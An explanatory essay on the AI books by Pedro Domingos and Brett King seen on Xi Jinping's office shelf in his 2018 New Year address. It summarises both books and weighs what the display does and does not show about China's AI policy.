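# The AI books on Xi Jinping's shelf in his 2018 New Year address

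## The New Year broadcast and how the two books were noticed

Every 31 December, Chinese state television broadcasts a New Year address by Xi Jinping, China's president and the general secretary of its Communist Party. Xi usually speaks from behind his office desk, with bookshelves on either side. During the 2018 address, broadcast on 31 December 2017, viewers spotted two popular books on artificial intelligence on his shelves, *The Master Algorithm* by Pedro Domingos and *Augmented* by Brett King. Within days, news sites in China and abroad had reported the find, mostly as a sign that China's leadership was serious about AI. Some people who later retold the story added that Xi had read the books, or that the books had set off China's AI programme.

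Domingos is a professor of computer science at the University of Washington and King is an Australian futurist, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why the world should pay attention to Xi Jinping's bookshelf* (2018). Domingos writes about machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program improves from data instead of following handwritten rules. King covers AI and other technologies that he expects to change daily life.

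### A yearly look into the office

People look this closely at the furniture because outsiders hardly ever see the room. It is in Zhongnanhai, the walled compound in Beijing where China's top leaders live and work. In January 2014, Time called the compound a "secret preserve" and contrasted it with the White House, where photographs of the building and its occupants are common.

The public first saw Xi's office on 31 December 2013, in his address for 2014. Users of Weibo, the Chinese microblogging platform, quickly noticed the framed photographs, which showed Xi with his father in a wheelchair, riding a bicycle with his daughter on the back, and playing football. They also noticed that the desk had two red telephones and no computer. Shanghai Daily's *Buzz after first look at president's office* collected some of the comments, including one by Dong Lu, an anchorman at the state broadcaster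 CCTV. Dong saw a mark of filial piety in the placing of Xi's parents' pictures on a higher shelf than those of the rest of the family. Nobody learned much about the books that year. Time could not make out any titles and saw mostly what looked like pristine multi-volume sets.

Two years later the titles were legible. After the address of 31 December 2015, internet users and some Chinese media shared close-ups from the CCTV footage on social media and drew up a reading list. It went viral over the weekend, and Zhang (2016) reported on it in *Readers digest Xi's bookshelf* for China Daily, the state's English-language newspaper. The list included the complete works of Lu Xun, writings by Lao She, *The Lessons of History* by Will and Ariel Durant, Descartes's *Geometry* in a science series from Peking University Press, and the Chinese edition of *World Order* by Henry Kissinger, the former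 US secretary of state. One blogger reposted the list and urged people to follow the president's example and read. Chan wrote in *Xi Jinping's office bookshelf photos provide a rural backdrop* that the photographs on the bookshelf had changed too, and that many viewers were apparently more interested in comparing the new ones than in the speech.

State media have never discouraged this attention. CGTN, the state's international channel, wrote in *Xi Jinping's New Year Address* that millions of people discuss the office photographs every year "and what signals they send". CCTV published its own interactive guide to the pictures for the 2021 address, according to the South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping framed as man of the people and the party*. By the end of 2017, whoever arranged the shelves had good reason to expect that people would zoom in on them.

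CGTN's list of the addresses Xi had given from this office covers 2014, 2015, 2016 and 2018 but not 2017, a detail that the English-language coverage left out. New Year viewers had therefore last seen the shelves on 31 December 2015, and a book that was "new" in the 2018 address could have arrived at any time in the following two years. The broadcast alone doesn't show whether the AI books came before or after the government's national AI plan of July 2017.

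### What stood on the shelves

*The reading list of Xi Jinping* (Joshi, 2018), a newspaper column by an Indian journalist who writes on international politics, gives the fullest description of the books in English. The usual texts of Marxism-Leninism, Mao and Deng were there, but Marx's *Capital* and *The Communist Manifesto* had moved within easier reach of the desk. Homer's *Odyssey* and Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* had been added to the Western literature, which already included Diderot, Rousseau, Dumas, Gogol, Turgenev and Pushkin. The new military works were books on the history of the People's Liberation Army, ancient Chinese texts on strategy and a military encyclopaedia.

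On economics, Joshi lists W. W. Rostow's classic on the stages of economic growth and books on ecological economics. He also lists *Money Changes Everything*, a history in which William Goetzmann argues that finance is the key to economic transformation, and Michele Wucker's *The Gray Rhino*, about dangers that people can see coming but still fall prey to. He then lists the two books on AI.

The two AI books were a small part of a large and mixed collection, and Joshi finds meaning in nearly all of it. He connects the military books with Xi's reform of the army, and Wucker's book with the fear of a crisis that could bring the system down. Half in jest, he reads Hemingway's old fisherman as a sign that holding power takes Xi a great deal of effort. A commentator with different interests could have used the same footage to write a column about debt or the army.

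The shelves also held 15 photographs, nine of which viewers had not seen there before. The new ones were:

- Xi with villagers in a poor part of Shanxi province, June 2017
- Xi with a family in Shibadong, a village in Hunan province, November 2013
- Xi making rice cakes with villagers in Jinggangshan, February 2016
- Xi and the rest of the party's top leadership reciting the admission oath in Shanghai, October 2017
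- Xi with ten officers who had received a military honour, July 2017
- Xi reviewing troops at the Zhurihe training base, July 2017
- Xi visiting border troops in Inner Mongolia, January 2014
- Xi with members of the Junior Police Call in Hong Kong, June 2017
- Xi with foreign leaders at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, May 2017

The six older photos showed Xi with his father, his mother, his wife and his daughter, Xi as a young man in uniform, and a second scene from the Shibadong visit, where he first used the phrase "targeted poverty alleviation". Newsgd's *Why do the 9 new photos appear on Xi's bookshelves* counted four photos about poverty relief among the 15, and noted that Xi raised the subject twice in the speech.

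### What Xi said, and what he left out

The pictures match the speech in more ways than Newsgd described. *Xi vows to press ahead with reform to reach 'ultimate triumph'* (Wang) gives the speech's length as 11 minutes, and the state news agency, Xinhua (2017), published the full text. Xi talks about the parade at Zhurihe, his trip to Hong Kong for the twentieth anniversary of its return to China, the Belt and Road Forum, and the promise to end rural poverty by 2020. Six of the nine new photographs show one of these subjects.

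The AI books have no such counterpart. Nowhere in the address does Xi mention artificial intelligence, or algorithms, or big data. He does have a passage on science and engineering, and it names ten achievements of 2017:

- the Huiyan ("Insight") space satellite
- the first flight of the C919 airliner
- a quantum computer
- yield tests of rice that grows in salty water
- the launch of the first aircraft carrier built in China
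- the Haiyi deep-sea glider
- a trial extraction of "combustible ice", a frozen form of natural gas, from under the sea
- the automated fourth phase of Shanghai's Yangshan port
- the main structure of the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao
- the Fuxing high-speed train

The automated port is probably the item on the list closest to AI. Foreigners who relied on Xinhua's English report, *President Xi delivers New Year speech vowing resolute reform in 2018* (2018), would have read about only two of these items, the airliner and the train.

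Xi's 2018 New Year speech did not mention AI, so the broadcast's only reference to it was the books on his shelf. He had already spoken about AI in public. In October 2017 he told the party congress that China should integrate the internet, big data and AI with the "real economy", a line that the World Economic Forum quotes. AI did appear in his address for 2026. The bilingual text from the Shenzhen Foreign Affairs Office, *国家主席习近平发表二〇二六年新年贺词* (2026), includes remarks on competition among large AI models, breakthroughs in Chinese-made chips and humanoid robots doing kung fu kicks.

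### From Chinese users to the English-language press

Chinese internet users spotted the books, and Shanghaiist, an English-language site about China, reported the find to readers abroad. Its post was up by Tuesday 2 January 2018, because The China Project's *Xi Jinping's New Year message* referred readers to it that day. The China Project wrote only about the photographs, which had made Chinese users curious "rather than anything [Xi] said". CGTN and Newsgd also explained the photographs and did not discuss the books. In China, the photographs seem to have drawn more attention than the books at first.

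On Wednesday 3 January a newsletter on Chinese politics, Sinocism, in *Xi's Bookshelf; Dialogue and Buttons*, quoted the Shanghaiist post under the heading of crowdsourced analysis. It joked that nobody needed "Pekingologists" any more, meaning the outside experts who infer Chinese politics from small public clues. The quoted sentence on the AI books begins: "He is reading texts on understanding AI, AR, algorithms, and machine learning". (AR is augmented reality, the overlaying of digital images on what a person sees.)

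Quartz, an American business site, reported the story the same day. The blogger WNU Editor reposted its opening paragraphs with the headline, "These are the two books that are helping Xi Jinping understand AI". The text was more careful than the headline, saying that users had "spotted" at least two books on AI on the shelf for the first time, which Quartz called the more surprising discovery of the year. Quartz also wrote that Xi had rearranged the two Marxist classics, as though he had moved them himself. A few days later, Joshi acknowledged that someone might have staged the office for the occasion.

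The technology site The Verge followed on 3 January with *Chinese netizens spot AI books on president Xi Jinping's bookshelf*. It credited Shanghaiist, "seen via Quartz", and added *War and Peace* and *Les Misérables* to the titles. The headline mentions only that people saw the books, but by the end of the article The Verge concludes that the intended message is "pretty clear" and that Xi "is busy studying up on the subject". Business Insider had the most literal headline of the group, which WNU Editor also preserved, saying that China's president "had 2 books about artificial intelligence on his shelf".

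The first English-language report in the chain, a Shanghaiist post, already said "He is reading" and not just that the books were on Xi's shelf. Business Insider then claimed less, but the stronger wording came back whenever a writer needed a livelier headline or ending. The full headline of Analytics India Magazine's trade-press article *These Are The Two Books On AI That Chinese President Xi Jinping* says he is reading both, though the article's last lines leave it to conjecture whether the books carried any message. In September 2018 the World Economic Forum opened an article by asking what Xi's "reading habits" reveal, and answered that they reveal quite a lot.

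None of these outlets reported whether Xi had read the two books, only that they appeared in the picture. The reports were also not all independent. The Verge had the story from Shanghaiist and Quartz. Joshi's column of 7 January lists the same three favourite authors as Quartz (Dickens, Victor Hugo and Paulo Coelho) in the same order, so he probably drew on Quartz or on a common source. Joshi acknowledged that interpreting the shelf presupposes that Xi has read the books or means to.

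### State media take up the story

Chinese state media confirmed that the books were on the shelf. A WeChat account run by the overseas edition of the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, sorted the visible books into eight categories and put *The Master Algorithm* and *Augmented* under "newly published leading edge scientific books". The account's name, *xuexi xiaozu*, means "study group" and is a pun on Xi's surname.

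The label comes from An (2018), in *Xi's bookshelf illustrates goal of developing AI powerhouse*, which China Daily published on 15 January with a photograph of the two books. An wrote that the books had drawn attention at home and abroad as soon as people saw them in the video. For the attention abroad he cited Business Insider, which had found it "interesting" that Xi owned them and had seen them as a sign of China's ambition in AI. Chinese users had noticed the books, American sites had then written about them, and now a Chinese state newspaper was citing the American reaction as evidence of what the books meant. An did not say that Xi had read either book, and he spent the rest of the article on Xi's speeches about technology, the French president's visit to Beijing that month and the growth of China's AI companies.

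Three months later, for World Book and Copyright Day on 23 April, China Daily's *Understanding China* (2018) included both AI books in an official selection of ten from Xi's shelves, chosen to help readers understand the country. The *Analects* of Confucius came first. The other choices included Marx's *Capital*, *The Art of War*, the *Classic of Poetry* and Xi's own *Up and Out of Poverty*.

China Daily treated the AI books differently from some of the others. For *The Art of War* it quoted a speech in which Xi had cited the opening lines, and for the *Analects* it noted that he often uses Confucian quotations. Its entry on *The Master Algorithm* has one sentence about the book, which An had already used in January, followed by Xi's remarks on AI and big data at the party congress. For *Augmented*, it reused An's text again, including a line about the "visionary tone" that Xi had set for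 Chinese AI. In January An had presented this as the opinion of Wu Fei, the head of an AI institute at Zhejiang University, but China Daily's April list stated it as fact without naming him.

China Daily's long feature on Xi's reading from April 2022, *A look at Xi Jinping's reading list*, mentions neither Domingos nor King. It opens with Xi at 15, hauling a suitcase full of books to a village in Shaanxi, and soon turns to the New Year broadcasts and the rare view they give of his shelves. It then goes through the works Xi has talked about or quoted over the years, from Shakespeare and Tagore to Lermontov and Hemingway.

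## What The Master Algorithm and Augmented argue

China Daily described *The Master Algorithm* in one sentence. Most of the book is a guide to machine learning for people who don't want equations. The title refers to a far more ambitious idea that Domingos builds on that material.

*The Master Algorithm* (Domingos, 2015) introduces machine learning as programming in reverse. Normally a programmer writes an algorithm, a precise sequence of instructions, and the computer applies it to data to produce a result. In machine learning, the computer receives the data and the desired results, and works out an algorithm that produces one from the other. This helps with skills that people have but can't explain. Nobody can write down exactly how they read a scrawled postcode, but a program can learn to do it from enough examples.

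Domingos writes in *Prologue to The Master Algorithm* that a single learning algorithm, the Master Algorithm, could, if it exists, get all knowledge from data, including knowledge that nobody has yet. When Worrall (2015) asked him to explain in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Revolutionize Our Lives*, Domingos answered that the algorithm would discover Newton's law of gravity from data on the planets and inclined planes, and the double helix from X-ray data on DNA. He said it would also learn to cure cancer from enough patient records.

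### The five schools

Domingos thinks researchers already have pieces of this learner. He sorts the researchers into five schools, or "tribes", each with its own general-purpose method. He explained the methods with small examples in a 2015 talk at Google.

Symbolists treat learning as deduction run backwards. Anyone who knows that Socrates is human and that humans are mortal can deduce that Socrates is mortal. A symbolist program starts with the facts that Socrates is human and that he is mortal, and looks for a rule that would connect them, in this case that humans are mortal. It checks the rule against other people and can then combine such rules to answer new questions. A laboratory robot called Eve uses this method to form hypotheses in molecular biology, runs the experiments itself and, according to Domingos, has discovered a malaria drug.

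Connectionists imitate the brain with networks of simple artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and fires if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a network should output 1 for a photo of a cat but outputs 0.2. Backpropagation starts from that error and goes back through the network layer by layer, calculating how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusting it a little. Deep learning is the current name for this school's work.

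Evolutionaries breed programs. The computer starts with random ones, tests them on a task and swaps parts between the best to make the next generation. In genetic programming, each program is a tree of operations, and the computer swaps whole branches. A tree bred this way can express Kepler's law that a planet's year is proportional to the square root of the cube of its distance from the sun.

For Bayesians, all knowledge is uncertain, and learning means updating probabilities as evidence comes in. In Domingos's example of a spam filter, half of all emails are spam, and the word "FREE" appears in 18% of spam and 2% of genuine mail. Out of 200 emails, 18 spam messages and 2 genuine ones will contain the word, so an email containing it has a 90% chance of being spam. A friend's name in the signature would lower that probability.

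Analogizers rely on similarity. Given a map that shows the cities of two countries but no border, the simplest method assigns every point to the country of the nearest city. A support vector machine, the school's best-known tool, uses only the cities near the border and draws a smooth line that stays as far from them as possible. Early film recommendation systems also worked by analogy, suggesting films liked by people with similar ratings.

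Domingos argues that each school can solve a problem that the others can't. For example, only symbolists can freely combine pieces of knowledge, and only analogizers can generalise from one or two cases. A household robot would face all five problems on a normal day, so it would need a learner that can solve them all.

### Markov logic, his candidate

Domingos starts the merger with the symbolists and the Bayesians. A strict logical rule such as "if an email contains 'FREE', it is spam" fails as soon as a friend writes about a FREE concert. A Markov logic network gives every rule a weight, so that breaking the rule makes a situation less probable but not impossible. The probability of a possible state of the world, x, is

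P(x) = (1/Z) · exp(w₁n₁(x) + w₂n₂(x) + …)

Here w₁ is the weight of the first rule, n₁(x) is the number of cases in which that rule holds in x, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

Take the spam rule alone, with a weight of 2.2, and a single email. Since exp(2.2) is about 9, a state in which the rule holds is nine times as probable as one in which it fails. An "if … then" rule fails only when the first part is true and the second is false:

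| Contains "FREE" | Spam | Rule | Relative weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | holds | 9 | 9/28 |
| yes | no | fails | 1 | 1/28 |
| no | yes | holds | 9 | 9/28 |
| no | no | holds | 9 | 9/28 |

The odds that an email with "FREE" in it is spam are therefore nine to one, the same 90% as before. If the rule's weight were zero, it would have no effect and the odds would be even, while a very large weight would make it behave like a rule in ordinary logic.

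A real network has many rules, and the learner has to find both the rules and their weights. Domingos proposed searching for rules with genetic programming, setting the weights with backpropagation and scoring the result by its Bayesian probability. This uses ideas from four of the five schools, but the analogizers' role is unclear from the talk. When an audience member asked about genetic programming, he said that nobody had tried it yet with Markov logic.

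Domingos was open about how far this was from the goal. *The Master Algorithm*, Joachim Kehr's 2023 review in OPS Journal, quotes him saying he "wouldn't be so rash" as to give his learner that name. It was not yet clear how general the learner was, and it didn't solve some important problems. At Google, Domingos said that even a successful merger of the five schools would still lack some major ideas. He told Worrall that the Master Algorithm could arrive tomorrow or in hundreds of years, though his gut feeling was that it would come within our lifetime.

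### Who controls the learners

Every company that deals with people online builds a partial model of them. Netflix models their taste in films and Amazon their taste in books. Domingos would like each person to have one complete model that could also advise them on jobs and houses, but he wants that person to control it. He said at Google that if anyone else held a model that described him better than his best friend could, they would have too much power. He proposes a new kind of company that would look after people's data as a bank looks after their money. People could inspect and correct their own models. Kehr likes the idea but doubts that the control would work in practice, and fears that people would only hand over more accurate data.

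Domingos worries about the people who use computers, not about a machine revolt, because computers have no will of their own. He told Worrall that machine learning could be a dangerous tool for anyone who wanted to build a surveillance state, and that citizens need to understand it so that it works for them and not just for companies or states. He also opposed a ban on robot soldiers, which don't get angry or frightened, and hoped that robots would one day do all the fighting.

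He gave a fuller argument in *The Hype, the Hope, and the Practical Realities of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 podcast from the Washington think tank ITIF. He said that people choose an AI system's objective, and that checking a solution is much easier than finding one. He compared this with DNA, which controls the animals it builds without understanding them. The comparison is less reassuring than he intended, because DNA also builds humans, and they use contraception, which stops them from passing their DNA on.

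### The criticism, and the hypothesis in 2026

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed *The Master Algorithm* for SIAM News in *Machine Learning and the Prospect of a Master Algorithm* (2015). He called the chapters on the five schools clear and balanced, and agreed that computers wouldn't develop goals of their own and enslave anyone. But he found the rest overwrought and sometimes plainly wrong, and the case for the central hypothesis incoherent.

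Domingos draws that case from several sciences, but Davis objected that words like "single", "universal" and "data" change their meaning from one argument to the next. From neuroscience, for example, Domingos takes the uniform structure of the brain's cortex as a hint that one algorithm does all the learning. Later he is willing to count a committee of very different algorithms as the Master Algorithm, but a uniform cortex would be evidence against such a committee. Davis also dismissed the suggestion that the algorithm could work out physics from a few hundred key experiments, a number he thought too low by a factor of at least a hundred.

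Domingos has a partial reply. He said at Google that each school's method comes with a mathematical proof that it can learn anything, given enough data. If so, universal learners already exist in theory, and the dispute is about how much data they need, which is where Davis's objection about the experiments applies.

Another of Davis's objections looks weaker now. He wrote that a Master Algorithm was unlike anything in computer science, where researchers crafted separate programs for narrow tasks. Neural networks have since become the main method in most of the field, and a single large network can now translate, write software and discuss medicine. These networks also do things that Domingos had credited to other schools: they combine pieces of knowledge in new ways, and they can often pick up a task from one or two examples. The idea of a general-purpose learner therefore looks much more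 plausible in 2026 than it did in 2015, although Domingos's argument that it would take all five schools looks less so. Davis still has a point about the data, because the networks learn from enormous quantities of text.

In 2021 Domingos expected the deep learning of the day to reach a limit far below human-level general intelligence. Networks have since become far more capable, and nobody has shown where the limit is. He still wants to merge the schools, but he has changed his method. In *Tensor Logic*, Domingos (2025) writes that Markov logic has been held back by the amount of computing needed for inference, which means getting answers out of a model. He now proposes a programming language in which every statement is an equation between tensors, which are arrays of numbers.

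The language is based on a similarity between logic and neural networks. Under one logical rule, for example, x is z's aunt if x is the sister of some y and y is a parent of z. One table of ones and zeros can record who is whose sister, and another can record who is whose parent. A program can then test whether x is z's aunt by multiplying the two matching entries for every possible y and adding up the results. If the total is above zero, such a y exists, and a final step turns the total into a 1. A layer of a neural network performs the same calculation, except that its tables hold learned fractions and its final step is smoother.

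A "temperature" setting controls how strictly such a program reasons. At zero it only makes logical deductions. At higher settings it can also apply conclusions about one object to similar objects, which restores the analogizers' approach. Domingos writes out examples from four schools in the new language, but none from genetic programming.

The paper describes a language and reports no experiments. *Implementing Tensor Logic* (2026) does report some, and confirms that logical rules and tensor operations give identical results on a test problem. On a standard test of guessing missing facts in a database, the method scored 0.31, where 1 would mean always ranking the right answer first. *Implementing Tensor Logic* did not aim for a record and acknowledges that the best current methods score higher. Other researchers, including Goessmann, Schütte and colleagues, are working on the same merger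 with similar mathematics. Their paper *A tensor network formalism for neuro-symbolic AI* (2026) calls it "a central open challenge".

### King's Augmented Age

*Augmented* is less about how AI works than about what living with it will be like. King was running Moven, a financial technology company, and had already written several books on the future of banking. The Singapore publisher Marshall Cavendish published the book in May 2016, with contributions from Alex Lightman, JP Rangaswami and Andy Lark. On its page for the book, the publisher now says that Xi "cited" it in his 2018 address, but it was only on the shelf.

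In *Augmented*, King divides the last 250 years into the industrial or machine age, the space age and the digital age. He calls the next period the Augmented Age and bases it on four themes: AI, health technology, smart infrastructure and "experience design", meaning technology that blends into everyday activities. In *Excerpt*, a chapter that the magazine Banking Exchange published in advance, he rejects the name others had given this period, the Second Machine Age, as too much of an economist's view, because he expects the biggest changes to be in how people live.

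Augmented's boldest claim is that the two decades to 2036 will bring more change than the previous 250 years did. Even in 2036 it will be hard to judge this, because the book offers no measure of change and the 250 years include the steam engine, electricity and antibiotics.

The individual forecasts are more concrete. The introduction, partly reproduced in Goodreads' *Augmented Quotes*, predicts that King's six-year-old son Thomas won't need a driving licence and probably won't own a car. Robots will clean his house, and his insurer will require him to wear a device that tells him when to see a doctor. On jobs, MX's *A Joyous Romp Through the Future* (2016) quotes King's prediction that banks, accountants and financial advisers will be among the hardest hit over the next 20 to 30 years.

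King is an optimist, but he and Domingos disagree on some points. Domingos wants people to control the data others hold about them, while King told Finovate in *Brett King and the Disruptions of the Augmented Age* that people without a digital identity may seem less trustworthy. *Augmented* also takes robot uprisings more seriously than *The Master Algorithm* does, arguing in one passage that robots need emotions "so they won't kill us all".

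Some of the forecasts are now due, or nearly so:

- **Human drivers.** King expected that progressive cities would have to ban them "in the next decade". Ten years on, driverless taxis carry passengers in several American and Chinese cities, but people may still drive there too. If he meant the 2020s, he has three years left.
- **Heart attacks.** The next generation of wearable devices was supposed to predict them. Smartwatches have been able to flag an irregular heartbeat since 2018, which is useful but much more modest.
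- **Financial advice.** This forecast runs to at least 2036, and so far the direction looks right. Next to King's chapter, Banking Exchange now advertises an October 2026 webinar, which warns banks that customers already ask ChatGPT and Claude which lender to trust.

### China, rivalry and the intended readers

Neither the prologue nor the first chapter of *The Master Algorithm* names China or discusses a national AI strategy. The first chapter has a few pages on security, written from an American point of view. Domingos describes unnamed "foreign attackers" who try to break into Pentagon computers, the National Security Agency's search for suspicious phone calls, and drones that fly in ever larger swarms. But he classes all the biggest threats to US security as asymmetric warfare, in which a weaker side such as a terrorist group attacks a stronger one, and a rival great power doesn't fit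 that description.

The chapter also has plenty of lines that would suit an article about an AI race. "Whoever has the best algorithms and the most data wins" is about companies such as Google. When Domingos calls learning an "arms race", he means Republicans and Democrats competing for voters.

In the prologue to *The Master Algorithm*, Domingos addresses curious readers, business people, scientists, students and experts. He also offers any "citizen or policymaker" a primer on the technology and on issues such as privacy, the future of work and robots in war. A head of government could be one of those readers, but Domingos doesn't tell governments how to get ahead of each other.

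*Augmented* is for general readers and people in business, especially banking. Simon Cocking, who reviewed it for Irish Tech News, reported that everyone from 13-year-old tech enthusiasts to managers of cultural institutions had picked up his copy. Going by the table of contents in YouScribe (2016), its 12 chapters cover subjects like robots, transport, banking, privacy and smart cities, and none is about China, government strategy or war. In the praise at the front, however, Christopher Harz, a defence analyst whom Lightman thanks in the acknowledgements for three decades of friendship, says the book should be required reading in defence and security organisations.

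## What two books on a shelf can show about Xi and Chinese policy

People drew conclusions about China's national AI programme from seeing the two books on Xi's shelf, although neither is a guide to running one. The story usually merges five claims: that the books were on the shelf, that someone placed them there to be seen, that Xi read them, that AI was a priority for China's leadership, and that the books influenced its policy. The evidence for these claims is very uneven. There is excellent evidence that AI was a priority, but almost none of it comes from the shelf.

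### On the shelf, and perhaps on purpose

The books were almost certainly on Xi's shelf. China Daily, a state newspaper, printed a photograph of them two weeks after the broadcast, and it is very unlikely to have invented titles for the president's office. The footage doesn't show how long the books had been there, though for *Augmented* it was 20 months at most.

It is harder to say whether someone placed the books for the camera. The best evidence is that someone changes the photographs between broadcasts. The South China Morning Post counted seven new ones in the address of December 2015, including one of Xi speaking at the United Nations. Chen wrote in *New photos displayed in Chinese President Xi Jinping's office* that the pictures in the December 2023 address are there to highlight the events and achievements of the past year.

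In *From External Propaganda to Mediated Public Diplomacy*, the Swansea University media researchers Wu, Thomas and Yu studied six of the addresses and called the whole office "strategically orchestrated". They took the three telephones on the desk as a sign of authority, and the folders and calendar as a sign of hard work. This is an interpretation of what the camera shows, not testimony from the people who arranged the room.

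At least one state publisher thinks a place on Xi's shelf is worth advertising. In publicity for its *China Yearbook*, Xinhua's publishing house boasts that the Chinese edition was "on prominent display" there during the New Year addresses from 2021 to 2023. Few people read a yearbook from cover to cover, which suggests that a book can be on the shelf for reasons other than being read.

Domingos had no doubt that the display was meant as a signal. In April 2018 he told Der Spiegel, in *Pedro Domingos on the Arms Race in Artificial Intelligence*, that the books were there "to send a message": "We really believe in artificial intelligence". Domingos knows a great deal about machine learning, but he had no inside knowledge of Xi's office. He hadn't known about the display before the speech and could only guess how his book had got there. He guessed that "Xi and his people" had noticed it because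 it was widely read in China.

That guess slightly weakens his interpretation. If an aide had stocked the shelf with recent bestsellers, the message might only have been that the president keeps up with new books. Chinese state media also didn't rush to point out a message about AI, and China Daily wrote about the books only after foreign sites had.

Joshi wrote that even if someone had dressed up the office for the occasion, "the very choice of the books has a meaning". Nobody reads everything in their own library, he argued, but the selection still reflects the owner's interests and, possibly, conceits. This seems right, but it doesn't tell us what the meaning is, and if an aide chose the books, they may reflect the aide's interests rather than Xi's.

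Whoever prepared the room probably knew that viewers would study the titles. It is plausible but unproven that they chose these two books to announce something about AI.

### Whether Xi read them

Der Spiegel introduced its interview with Domingos by saying Xi had let it be known that he had read *The Master Algorithm*, like Bill Gates and Google's Eric Schmidt before him. The only evidence it gave was that viewers had seen a copy on Xi's shelf. Domingos didn't claim in the interview that Xi had read it.

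When Xi has read a book, he often says so. China Daily's 2022 *Xi Focus-Closeup* feature on his reading list gives many examples. In London he named eight Shakespeare plays he had read, and in India he named four works by Tagore. He has talked about the bishop's kindness to Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*. In Cuba he visited the breakwater at Cojímar because he wanted to know what Hemingway was thinking when he wrote *The Old Man and the Sea*.

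There is nothing like this for Domingos or King. The feature doesn't mention either book, but An's January 2018 article is more telling because it was about those two books. An collected a wide range of material on Xi and technology, including a factory visit in Xuzhou and a signed article by Xi in the German press. A remark by Xi about either book would have been the best material in the piece, but it contains none. Nor do the entries for *The Master Algorithm* and *Augmented* in China Daily's April 2018 list.

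Xi's silence about the books is weak evidence that he didn't read them. Leaders quote Shakespeare in London and Tagore in India to please their hosts, and a popular guide to machine learning is much less useful for that. Xi may have read both books closely, skimmed them, asked for a summary or never opened them.

### What was public before the broadcast

Anyone who wanted to know whether AI was a priority could have found out in the summer of 2017. On 20 July the State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. An English version by Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017), in *Full Translation*, followed within two weeks. The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and set goals for three dates, each with a target for the size of the industry:

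| By | Goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep up with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory, and a world lead in some technologies | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | A world lead in theory, technology and applications, as the world's main centre of AI innovation | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

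The plan therefore called for the core industry to grow nearly sevenfold in the ten years after 2020. It also listed China's weaknesses, including a lack of major original results in core algorithms and high-end chips, and far too few leading researchers.

In October, Xi included AI in his speech to the party congress. In December he spoke about it at a Politburo study session, where experts lecture the party's top leaders and Xi sets out priorities. According to An, Xi said there that the internet, big data, AI and the real economy should be interconnected, and he stressed the use of big data in government.

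Also in December, the industry ministry published a three-year plan for using AI in cars, robotics, healthcare and other sectors. DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy into English, translated this plan too. Its *Translation* (2018) describes the December plan as one of several documents that fill in the details of the July plan, and says it includes some concrete measures of progress up to 2020.

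All of this came before the broadcast. Domingos told Der Spiegel that he was "not extremely surprised" to find his book on the shelf because the Chinese government had already announced that it wanted to dominate in AI.

Xi talked about AI in two of his own speeches that autumn and winter, and these are better evidence of what he cares about than a shelf that an aide may have filled. The books stood in his own office, so they may still add something about him personally that a cabinet document, which shows what the government wants, does not.

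The shelf does not show how high AI ranked among Xi's priorities. The two books stood among many on other subjects, and Xi did not mention AI in the speech.

### How far the books should move anyone

A small calculation can separate what the books revealed from what they merely confirmed. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose that books like these are three times as likely to appear on the shelf when AI is a priority for the leadership as when it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability, then takes a simple form:

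odds after seeing the books = odds before × 3

A reader who knows nothing about Chinese technology policy might start at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. Seeing the books triples the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%, a gain of 25 percentage points. A reader who knows about the 2017 AI plan might start at 95%, or 19 to 1. Seeing the books also triples this reader's odds, to 57 to 1, but that is about 98%, a gain of only about three points.

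This may be partly why the story got so much attention abroad. The bookshelf was news to people who had never heard of the plan. But they would have learned far more from the plan, which had been available in English since August.

The factor of three may also be too high. If someone had filled the shelf with books popular in China, these two might have been almost as likely to appear there without any AI policy. With a factor of 1.5, the first reader reaches only 60% and the second just under 97%.

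It would also be a mistake to treat the books as separate clues and multiply by three twice, which would take the first reader to 90%. A person who puts one book about AI on a shelf is quite likely to add another, so the second adds little evidence.

The commentators also chose which titles to write about after seeing the shelf, which the formula doesn't account for. Given enough titles, anyone who already knows China's main policies will find a few that match and can easily forget the others.

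### Homer, Hemingway and the gray rhino

Those other titles are a good test of inferring policy from books. If *The Master Algorithm* signals AI policy, then the *Odyssey*, which was also new that year, should signal something too, but it is hard to think of a policy it would match. A simpler explanation for *The Old Man and the Sea* is that Xi likes it. Someone who read it as a message about the burdens of power, as Joshi did half in jest, could easily mistake a favourite novel for a political statement.

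*The Gray Rhino*, Wucker's book about dangers in plain sight, is much more like the AI books. A Chinese edition came out in February 2017. That July, China's leaders held their five-yearly financial work conference to discuss risks such as rising debt and loosely regulated lending.

Two days after it ended, the People's Daily warned against "black swans" (shocks that nobody expects) and "gray rhinos", as Leng reported in *Beijing watches out for 'grey rhino' and 'black swan'*. *Will the Gray Rhino Harm China's Young Market Economy?* (2017), by Yangtze IDEI, a research institute at Nanjing University, dated the front-page commentary to 17 July and noted that "gray rhino" had suddenly become a buzzword. The following week, Xinhua's *Watch out for 'grey rhino' in jungle of financial risks* (2017) told English readers that China's own gray rhino was the rapid build-up of financial risk from debt-funded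 investment.

The term had therefore been in official use for more than five months when viewers saw the book behind Xi. They could correctly infer from the shelf that the leadership was worried about debt, but a front-page commentary in the People's Daily had already made that worry public. The leadership's interest in AI was also public before viewers saw the AI books, since the State Council had released its AI plan three days after that commentary.

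Some of the titles match official priorities, and at least one matches Xi's personal taste. But outsiders can tell which are which only if they already know those priorities and that taste, so the shelf is a poor way to discover a policy.

### What Xi's later speeches add

On 31 October 2018 the Politburo held its first study session on AI. Gao Wen, a Peking University professor and a member of the committee advising on the 2017 AI plan, gave the lecture, and Xi then spoke at length. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the official report, he compared AI to the lead goose of a flock and insisted that China must have the core technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". He listed uses from medicine and care for the elderly to public security, and told officials at all levels to study the latest science and technology.

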